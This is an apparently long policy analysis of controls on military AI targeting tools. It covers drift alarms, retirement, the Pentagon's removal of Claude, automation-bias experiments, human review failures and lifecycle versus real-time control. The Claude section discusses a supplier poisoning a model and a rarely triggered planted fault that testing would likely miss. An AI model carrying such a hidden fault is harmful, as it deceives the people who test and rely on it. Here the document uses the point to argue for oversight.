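Tradewind AI tells teams to prepare procedures for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that behaves in unintended ways. The right response depends on the cause. Rollback works if a new version introduced the fault. If the enemy has changed its camouflage, the old version may be just as wrong, and the brigade needs to suspend the tool while someone investigates.

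The drift alarm can help with this decision. After one alarm, the brigade might continue to use the flags to direct drones but stop nominating targets from them. After a second alarm within seven days, it would suspend the tool altogether. Two alarms would fall in the same seven days about once in 5,000 weeks if the error rate had not changed, and in about 96 per cent of weeks if it had doubled.

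If ground truth arrives ten days late, the targeting cell may still hold almost two weeks of doubtful flags when the brigade suspends the tool. The log should let the project owner list and recall those flags before anyone attacks the flagged targets. A duty officer should be able to suspend the tool without asking permission. Only the officer who approved the tool should be able to restart it, because otherwise a commander in the middle of a battle could do so too easily.

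### Retiring the tool

The last stage of the AutoPractices toolkit is "review, reuse, and/or retire". A panel of military, legal, political and technical experts compares the system's results in use with the original risk assessment. It then records whether the army should keep, update, pause or discontinue the system, or reuse the hardware. The panel reports its findings to the developers and decision-makers.

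Tradewind AI proposes settling part of this in advance, with a plan that lists conditions for retiring the system automatically. For the vehicle tool, the conditions might be that the supplier ends support, that two rounds of retraining have failed to fix a known fault, or that the brigade has had no usable ground truth for 60 days. Users may have grown fond of a tool that no longer works well, and with automatic conditions nobody has to argue for taking it away. The approving officer could still grant a short extension, as with an agent's expiring approval.

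**Data and model weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An enemy who captured them could test disguises against the tool at leisure, and its successor might have the same weaknesses. The army should delete the weights from vehicles, laptops and allies' networks, and keep one sealed copy. Tradewind AI requires procedures for hardware, software and data that follow law and policy and prevent harmful reuse. The images need particular care because they may show where thousands of civilians live and travel.

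**Records for investigations.** To reconstruct a disputed flag, an investigator needs the original image, the model version that assessed it, the model's settings, and software that can still run the model. If the supplier has the only copy of the weights, the contract should require it to preserve them. These records must be kept for more than a few years, because the International Criminal Court's statute sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes.

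**Units that depend on the tool.** Suppose the brigade cut its team from eight analysts to four after the tool arrived. When the army retires the tool, those four have to search every image, and they may be out of practice. The brigade will need more analysts or a smaller search area. Other software, such as a program that plans drone routes, may depend on the tool's flags, so the army needs a current list of connections. Tradewind AI asks teams to tell users the timetable and the reasons in advance, which gives units time to rebuild the skill.

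**Reuse elsewhere.** Another brigade might want the tool, or a border force might want it to look for smugglers. The border force would be using it in a new place, with new users and for a new purpose, so it should test the tool as if it were new. The images may be more valuable than the model if the army knows where each one came from. The AutoPractices participants recommend recording this history and reviewing feedback data before using it in an update. If the next supplier trained its model on the analysts' old decisions without checking them, the model would learn the analysts' mistakes.

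### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

An army may also have to withdraw software for reasons unrelated to its error rate. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's language model for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the district court's order, the company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for surveillance by AI. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations.

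On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo ordering Anthropic's products off all systems and networks within 180 days. The district court dates the memo to 5 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court dates it to 6 March. Both dates put the deadline at the start of September.

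The department missed the deadline by about a month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models and Maven had switched "months ago". In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites the BBC as saying that the delay arose because Claude was part of several systems. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. Palantir runs Maven, so it had an interest in describing the switch as smooth.

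Michael said that warfighters using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. These preferences are weak evidence of accuracy, because a fast, fluent model can still misread an intelligence report. Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

The courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The court set aside a designation made under a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries, but stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that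 the 2018 law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. The dissenting judge thought the law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

Both cases dealt with how far a buyer can control a supplier's updates. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The district court found that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it, and the government shifted to arguing that a future version might be "poisoned". The court found no explanation in the record of why testing each version before use would be insufficient. The appeals court gave more weight to Anthropic's role in training every new version, because the department could not use models that stayed "trapped in amber".

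Testing would probably catch a general decline in quality, but it might miss a planted fault that rarely appears. If one prompt in 100,000 triggered the fault, a test of 1,000 prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. This calls for caution with any supplier. The government conceded in the district court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so the models replacing Claude need equally careful tests.

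The case also shows the value of knowing where a model is used. The appeals court accepted that the department could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and cost of examining every contractor's use of Claude. With an up-to-date register of those uses, the department could have examined them much faster and removed the model first where it mattered most. Six months is a reasonable time to change suppliers, but it would be far too long if the model were putting civilians in danger.

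The appeals court's ruling leaves the broader designation in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. Even if Anthropic wins, the department need not take Claude back. If the department did, it would probably receive a newer model than the one it removed and would have to start testing again.

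## What human review can catch during operations

A drift alarm needs at least one day of results, and often many days, before it can sound. Until then, only the analyst and the commander can stop a wrong flag from leading to an attack. How many wrong flags they stop depends partly on their skill and partly on working conditions that the army can arrange in advance.

### What a reviewer needs

To judge whether a flag is wrong, the analyst needs time and information that didn't come from the tool. If she sees only the cropped image the tool selected, the shadow that caused the error may mislead her too. Video from a second drone or a map of local bus routes could contradict the flag. Davison of the ICRC stressed both time and cross-checking at the 2023 session that Woodcock recorded, and added that users must understand a system's limits before they can challenge its output.

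She also needs the authority to reject a flag, and her rejection should stop it unless someone more senior overrules her in writing. If the brigade counts rejected flags as lost targets when it appraises her work, she will probably learn to accept doubtful ones. The army should therefore examine honest refusals that turn out to be wrong, but not punish them.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and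 trained or that this work was still in progress.

Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that very short training courses might give analysts enough knowledge to trust the tool but not enough to doubt it. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake. Participants had averaged only 53 per cent in the practice rounds, where guessing would score 50, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

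In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

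| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when AI advice was right, as a share of the rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the result. But the cadets also took the test three years later than the public, and they all came from one American institution, while the public sample covered nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

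They also conclude that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice, but this part of the study is weaker. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, one would expect about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct first answer after receiving matching advice would then count as averse to algorithms.

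The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues read this as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was. An army could therefore also mislead its analysts by overstating how well it had tested a tool.

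The advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time, so they are a poor guide to how people use a tool that is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This suggests that the vehicle tool's wrong flags may be hardest to catch near the front line, where 90 per cent of flags are right and an analyst may go an hour without seeing a bad one. The experiments also did not test whether people notice what a system has left out.

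### Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews have worked with automated advice for decades, and have at times trusted it too much and at times too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and its means of telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews could intervene, but their routines gave them little reason to do so.

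Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for cruisers and destroyers, can also fire automatically, but Navy practice generally gives the ship's captain more choice about how much to automate. The captain approves rules that fit the mission and the expected threat, and can reserve automatic fire for attacks that are too fast or too large for people to handle. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* gives the usual argument for automating missile defence, that many simultaneous threats would overwhelm a human operator. Under the Navy's approach, someone at least has to decide how much to automate for each mission.

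Human review did not prevent disaster in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Navy's investigation described the mistake more narrowly. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Better use of the system's information would probably have saved the passengers.

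The contrast between the two systems is suggestive, but it cannot show which practice is safer, because the Patriot and Vincennes crews faced different threats, 15 years apart, with different equipment. Air defence is also a narrower problem than finding targets on the ground. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns against extending autonomous targeting from constrained air-defence settings to cities and ground operations, where AI software may meet conditions unlike its training data. An analyst looking at a town has to recognise more kinds of object than an air-defence crew does, including school buses, farm machinery and delivery vans, any of which an enemy might also be using.

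### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the magazine, officers often checked little more than whether the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

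The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also think the initial reports that review took only seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

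That explanation is hardly reassuring. If a commander accepts a lower level of confidence, more wrong names reach the analysts, however long they spend on each one. Checking only a target's sex would also miss most mistakes of identity, such as confusing a militant with a male neighbour who has inherited his phone. The public evidence doesn't settle how long reviews usually took. Time-stamped records of each approval could settle it, if Israel kept them and lets independent investigators see them.

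The same arithmetic applies to the vehicle tool. On the day when it raises 293 flags, 198 of them wrong, the brigade could plan for either of these reviews.

| | Three minutes per flag | Twenty seconds per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all 293 flags | 14.7 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Flags one analyst could check in eight hours without a break | 160 | 1,440 |
| Wrong flags that reach the targeting cell | 20 | 99 |

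The last row assumes that careful analysts reject 178 of the wrong flags, as they did in the earlier trial, and that hurried ones reject half. The second figure is a guess, and the army would have to measure it. On these assumptions, the longer review takes 13 extra hours and stops 79 more wrong flags, or about ten minutes of work for each additional wrong flag stopped. The extra staff time would cost little compared with other military spending, but finding the hours on the day is difficult.

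Commanders can get more value from analysts' review hours by letting analysts vary the time they spend on each flag. An analyst might reject an obvious bus in ten seconds and spend six minutes on a covered lorry. An average of three minutes per flag could therefore reflect good or bad work, so anyone reviewing the log should check how long the accepted flags took.

### The school at Minab

More time with the same information does not always help. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. American forces were attacking an Iranian base next door, which the school building had once belonged to. Officers at Central Command had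 created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Reuters (2026) also reported, citing two sources, that outdated targeting data might be the cause. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, gave the same account of the coordinates. All three organisations relied on unnamed people who knew about the investigation, and some of those people may have spoken to more than one of them. American responsibility and the outdated data are still the best-supported parts of the story. The death toll is less certain. Iran's ambassador said 150 students had died, Iranian state media reported the deaths of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, and a UN mission later counted 157 deaths in all.

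The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own account of the strike. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members who were involved (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). As of 23 October, the Pentagon still had not published them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*), and the role of AI remained unresolved.

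The allegations about AI come mainly from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cited officials involved in the unreleased review and reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises the findings. The officials named overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. They did not single out AI as the cause, as the newsletter's headline does. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had published nothing that could confirm his belief.

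The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a further allegation, reported by CNN, that people had warnings and did not act on them. If this is true, the failure was at least partly one of authority or communication, and a better screen for the person approving the target would not have solved it.

Whatever Maven did, the outdated data explain why human approval could fail. A reviewer who opened the old record would have seen a military building at the right coordinates. Three more minutes with that record would not have revealed the error, but a recent image might have. A source quoted by The Intercept (2026) said the normal practice was to corroborate a target with other intelligence and assess it, including the civilians present, in as near real time as possible. Human Rights Watch argued that using outdated intelligence showed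 a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires.

Other people might have caught the error before the coordinates reached a commander. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians, but Hegseth scaled it back dramatically soon after taking office, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Nobody has shown publicly that a full-strength office would have noticed this school. But keeping lists of schools and hospitals up to date is slow work that a reviewer cannot do in the minutes before a strike.

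In July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require human oversight or approval for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons and make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The second requirement is more useful for decision support, but Minab shows a gap in it. A commander could comply by checking Maven's recommendation against the same outdated database record that had produced it, since that record is a non-AI source. The rule should therefore require a recent source with a separate origin from the data behind the recommendation.

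### The congressional hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They appeared before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

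A reviewer can sign off on a target without being able to tell whether it is genuine. If software produces recommendations faster than staff can check them, the number of approvals can rise without any increase in checking.

The hearing gathered expert opinion, mostly from organisations that study or campaign on these dangers, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of reviewers at work would be. The West Point experiment gives some support to the opposite view, since the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice within seconds. However, they had a guide to the aircraft's features in front of them and were choosing between two answers. The experiment did not test them with an out-of-date guide, which would have been closer to what happened at Minab.

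Pace alone doesn't prove that review was superficial either. During the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces to strike about 340 targets a day. If checking each target took one person an hour, 43 people working eight-hour shifts could check them all, and a large headquarters could supply that many. Critics and defenders of the Pentagon would both need to know how many hours staff spent on each target and how many recommendations they refused. Without these figures, Human Rights Watch has called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states put rules and guarantees in place. A moratorium would prevent errors that come from AI, but it would not have corrected the Defense Intelligence Agency's old data.

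### Showing uncertainty

Designers can help the analyst by showing her how the tool might be wrong. A confidence score of 0.9 helps her less than a note that the image is darker than any in the tests, or that four in ten flags on snow-covered vehicles were wrong. Pavlin, the Thales scientist at the 2023 session, said developers were trying to build in mechanisms that warn when a system may be less reliable. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, suggested that software which proposes actions should show several options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. He thought this would encourage a more critical attitude than showing only the answer with the highest probability.

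More explanation can also do harm. Van Diggelen warned that users may not have time to read it all. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the review, the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. The vehicle tool could have the analyst classify the vehicle herself before showing its answer. This would add a few seconds per flag, and the log would record how often her first judgement differed from the tool's.

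### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

The army can measure how well analysts are reviewing by mixing flags known to be false into their work. These flags would test the analysts, unlike the planted images in the drift check, which tested the tool. Airports test their luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of bags.

Suppose each analyst receives ten planted false flags per shift, and an alert analyst rejects nine in ten on average. If she rejects seven or fewer, a supervisor looks into her workload. An alert analyst would reject seven or fewer by chance on about 7 per cent of shifts, while one who had slipped to rejecting half would do so on about 95 per cent. At three minutes each, the planted flags take half an hour of the shift.

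The main argument for planting test images in analysts' work is that it directly measures whether they catch errors. It also gives them regular experience of errors, which matters if accurate tools make people complacent. Nobody appears to have published a trial with targeting staff, so the effect on their vigilance is uncertain. Analysts may learn to recognise the planted images, or spend their effort on passing the test. Poor results should lead to rest or extra staff rather than punishment, because analysts who fear punishment will start rejecting everything that looks doubtful.

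### Recording refusals

A log of rejected flags can show that review has become a formality. In the trial of the vehicle tool, analysts rejected 183 of the 293 flags. If they rejected only 30 on a similar day, the project owner should ask why. Near the front line, where nine flags in ten are right, a low rejection rate would be normal, so the army has to compare the rate with the share of wrong flags it expects in that area. It also needs planted errors or later confirmation to tell whether a low rate is due to a good tool or an inattentive analyst.

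The log should include what happened after each refusal. If a commander restored half of the rejected flags, the analyst has little authority in practice. Some of those reversals might have been right, as the Vincennes case suggests, so investigators would also need the commander's reasons.

Armed forces do not always keep even a basic record of when they used AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when the US Department of War was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Without that information, nobody can compare the refusal rate for AI-generated targets with the rate for other targets. Keeping better records would require few resources, and the other remedies depend on it, though it would not stop a bad strike by itself.

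### Limiting the tempo

The army can limit each analyst's flags per hour as well as per shift. If 60 flags arrive in an hour and an analyst can review 20, the software could hold the other 40 in a queue, with the most urgent first, or share them with two more analysts. A flag still in the queue could help direct a drone, but nobody could use it to nominate a target.

There is little experimental evidence for limits of this kind. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with images that hid more of the aircraft, which also gave participants a better reason to rely on advice, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of speed. A more useful trial would have trained analysts review the same flags with 20 seconds, one minute and three minutes for each, and count the errors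 they missed. It would need only stored images and a few days of the analysts' time.

At the 2023 session, Davison asked whether humanitarian law itself sets a speed limit, because it requires human judgements that take time. No treaty specifies a number of minutes, and a fixed minimum for every target would be hard to defend. If rockets are already landing on the brigade, waiting for a full review may lead to more deaths than it prevents. In such an emergency, the commander could be allowed to raise the limit for an hour, with a written reason and a later review of every flag accepted in that time. If an army used this power every day, that would show it had too few people to check the flags its system produced.

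## Can lifecycle controls replace real-time override?

An army that never has enough analysts might test the vehicle-flagging tool more thoroughly and narrow its operating limits instead of relying on anyone to catch a wrong flag before an attack. British policy doesn't rule this out, and other governments have described human control in ways that seem to allow it.

An army could remove human control by connecting the tool to a weapon, so that flagging a target triggered an attack without anyone's approval. The combination would be an autonomous weapon, subject to whatever rules apply to those. Alternatively, the army could keep a commander who formally approves each target but has no real chance to check it. Boardman and McNeish report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that diplomats at the UN call this "nominal" human control. The commander can become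 a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system they could not influence. Nominal control is the greater danger in decision support, because an army can end up with it by cutting staff, without ever deciding to remove human control.

### When a person cannot intervene

Boardman and McNeish, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, argue that supervising a system in real time is sometimes impossible and sometimes undesirable. Jamming or bad weather can cut the link to it. Some threats arrive too fast for people to respond, particularly in point defence, which protects a single ship or site. There may also be more systems than people can watch, or data too complex for anyone to process. In such cases, they think people may only be able to exercise control beforehand or indirectly. Their paper does not represent the ministry's views.

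A commander exercises prior control by deciding where, when and how a system may operate, and under what conditions it must stop. For the vehicle tool, the commander might switch flagging off at dusk and exclude everything within 500 metres of a listed school. Software applies such rules the same way to the first and last images of a shift, which no analyst can do. But the school exclusion is useless if the list is as out of date as the records behind the Minab strike.

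Early choices can also prevent as many errors as review does. In the planning example, the stricter setting cut the tool's wrong flags from 20 a day to six. An analyst would have to catch 70 per cent of the original 20 to do as well. However, the tool also missed 36 more military vehicles under the stricter setting. Boardman and McNeish cite Umbrello, who regards control over a system's design as more stringent than control during its use, because a supervisor who can intervene may still not understand why the system behaves as it does.

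NATO research group HFM-330, on which Boardman served, also treats control as something people can exercise in advance. In its December 2025 report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the group asks whether control is real-time or prior, exercised by one person or many, and direct or indirect. GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* counts 17 potential methods of control in the report. Nordic Defence Sector says they range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and organisational training, and that the group found no universal solution and hopes the methods will lead to further research. The methods are therefore candidates, and nobody has shown that they can replace an override. Some would strengthen an override. For instance, a measure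 of situational awareness could show whether an analyst understands what is happening when she accepts a flag.

The group's working definition of control is people's ability to make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system, to produce an effect they want or prevent one they don't. "In time" could mean three minutes or three months before an attack, so the definition doesn't settle whether prior control is enough. The six dimensions behind it, which an earlier NATO team developed, are more useful. The table applies them to the vehicle tool.

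| Dimension of control | What the army can settle in advance | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | A rule that an analyst's rejection stops a flag | Whether a commander presses her to accept it |
| Ability to affect the system | Operating limits and automatic shut-offs | Rejecting one particular flag |
| Time | A cap on flags per shift | How many urgent flags arrive together |
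| Understanding of the situation | Current maps and a second source of images | Who is in the lorry today |
| Understanding of the system | Training on its known failures | Whether this image is unlike those in the tests |
| Ability to predict its behaviour | Trials in each declared condition | How it responds to a disguise nobody has tried |

The momentary part shrinks when the setting is simple and the period of use is short. One requirement Boardman and McNeish suggest for designers is that people get enough information to understand the likely situation in which a system will act unsupervised. An air-defence crew might understand it for the next ten minutes over open sea, but a brigade commander could not for the whole 60 days of the tool's approval, over farmland where people live and work. Boardman and McNeish also admit that reassessing human control quickly during an operation will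 be difficult, and that people may lose control of a group of connected systems even if they control each one separately.

### The UN principle and Australia's "system of control"

Governments have already accepted that human involvement need not come only at the moment of use. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin record in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons added a principle on human-machine interaction in 2019, one of its 11 guiding principles. Under this principle, the interaction may take various forms "and be implemented at various stages" of a weapon's life cycle, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The 2023 summit session that Woodcock recorded for the Asser Institute applied the same principle to decision support.

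Supporters of replacement can cite the principle's phrase about various stages, but the principle also requires an army that gives up the override to show that its remaining controls keep the use lawful. A government can also accept responsibility across the lifecycle without giving up the override. The Government of Canada's *Canada Commentary on the Guiding Principles* (2022) endorses lifecycle responsibility and still concludes that nobody could use fully autonomous weapons in compliance with humanitarian law.

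Australia has developed the idea furthest. It presented a working paper on its "system of control" at the UN talks in 2019 (Digital Watch, *UN GGE on LAWS*). In *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, Sanders (2024), a former legal officer in the Australian Army, compares the system to the controls on a rifle. A government decides to buy the rifle, testers check that it shoots straight, lawyers confirm that it is lawful, instructors train the soldier, and commanders set rules for opening fire. The Australian system has nine stages of this kind, starting with national strategy, and a review after each operation feeds back into all of them.

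On this view, an autonomous weapon with good enough design and tight enough limits could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. The hardest problem is proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, because both the harm and the advantage change with the time, the place and the course of the battle. Under the Australian approach, programmers or commanders could bar the weapon in advance from striking whenever it cannot adequately assess those factors.

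Sanders considers the approach a useful framework that still lacks legal standards. Someone must decide which rules of war depend so heavily on context that a person has to apply them in real time, and Australia had not published an answer. She also warns that armies could adopt the approach in a "facile way", because it largely describes how they already buy and use weapons.

Australia makes more modest claims about decision support. The Australian Government's *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025), which deals with military AI other than autonomous weapons, describes layers of technical, legal and doctrinal controls and refers to AI applied "in concert with human judgement". Australia has therefore not argued that the layers would make an analyst's judgement unnecessary.

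### What the law requires at the moment of attack

The legal objection to replacing real-time override rests on Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol, which requires the people who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a covered lorry at 10:00, and at 10:12 a drone shows children climbing into the back. The duty to suspend the attack arises at 10:12, and earlier testing could not have shown that the children would be there. An automatic rule might stop the attack, but only if a designer had anticipated the problem and the software recognised a child.

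The ICRC holds that people have to judge each attack in its circumstances. For autonomous weapons, it favours limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which are lifecycle controls. It also regards human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate as a minimum, but not a complete solution. Argentina and 22 other states (2022) asked the UN experts to recognise that the human element is central to the use of force. In a statement addressed to Australia, Human Rights Watch (2024) objected on principle to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, which it said "crosses a dangerous line".

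The Australian Human Rights Commission goes further, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. It wants an informed person in the loop wherever AI makes critical decisions or recommendations, which would include the vehicle tool. It also wants a ban on lethal technology that cannot work that way. The commission thinks AI arguably cannot apply the proportionality rule, however much the technology improves, because a machine cannot understand the value of a human life.

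Supporters of replacement reply that the law already accepts attacks nobody can stop. A gunner cannot recall a shell in flight, and Article 57 requires only what is feasible. On this view, a commander who sets narrow limits has made the legal judgement in advance. The argument is convincing when the gap between judgement and effect is a minute or two and little can change, but much weaker when the gap is long. An army also should not be able to escape the duty to suspend an attack by designing a system that cannot be stopped. In decision support, stopping is usually easy, since an analyst can dismiss a flag with one click.

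States have not agreed on where prior judgement stops being enough. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, shows broad support for a treaty, but the compromise that ended the November 2026 talks did not open negotiations on one. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

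An earlier UN draft had included limits on targets, duration, area and scale. Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal review, supported these limits but found that the draft lacked a key requirement, that users adequately understand the system and its likely effects where they use it. That omission is serious for any scheme of prior control, because a commander who doesn't know that the vehicle tool fails in snow has no reason to rule out using it in snow.

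### When many people share responsibility

Sanders also worries that when control is spread over many stages, everyone may assume that legal compliance is "someone else’s problem". Small risks can also add up across stages. Suppose officials at each of the nine Australian stages accept a 1 per cent chance of leaving a serious fault in the system, and the faults are independent. The chance that at least one fault remains is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 per cent, although nobody approved a risk above 1 per cent.

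The Human Rights Commission told the Australian parliament that autonomous weapons could create a "responsibility vacuum", because programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians could all be candidates for blame, yet perhaps none would be liable. The international lawyer Liivoja accepted that perhaps no individual would have the intent that criminal law requires, but replied that the state would still be responsible because it had chosen to use the system. The parliamentary subcommittee agreed with him.

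Liivoja is right about the law, but state responsibility does little to make a project office careful, because governments normally invoke it against each other after the harm is done. Supporters of lifecycle controls can fairly reply that blaming only a hurried analyst is worse. Making named officials answerable for the early decisions would address that concern, but the commander would still answer for the attack, and so must keep enough control over it to be fairly held responsible.

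### Does the speed argument apply to decision support?

Air defence offers the most persuasive examples of people being too slow. A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second will arrive in 67 seconds. If 12 arrive together, an operator who handled them one after another would have less than six seconds for each, before allowing for the flight time of the ship's own interceptors. Rules that the captain approved beforehand may be the only way to save the ship.

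Planners usually have far longer. If the vehicle tool flags a parked lorry at 08:00 for an attack at 14:00, a three-minute check takes less than 1 per cent of the six hours available. Even the deliberately stressed staff in the third DASH experiment took about 19 minutes.

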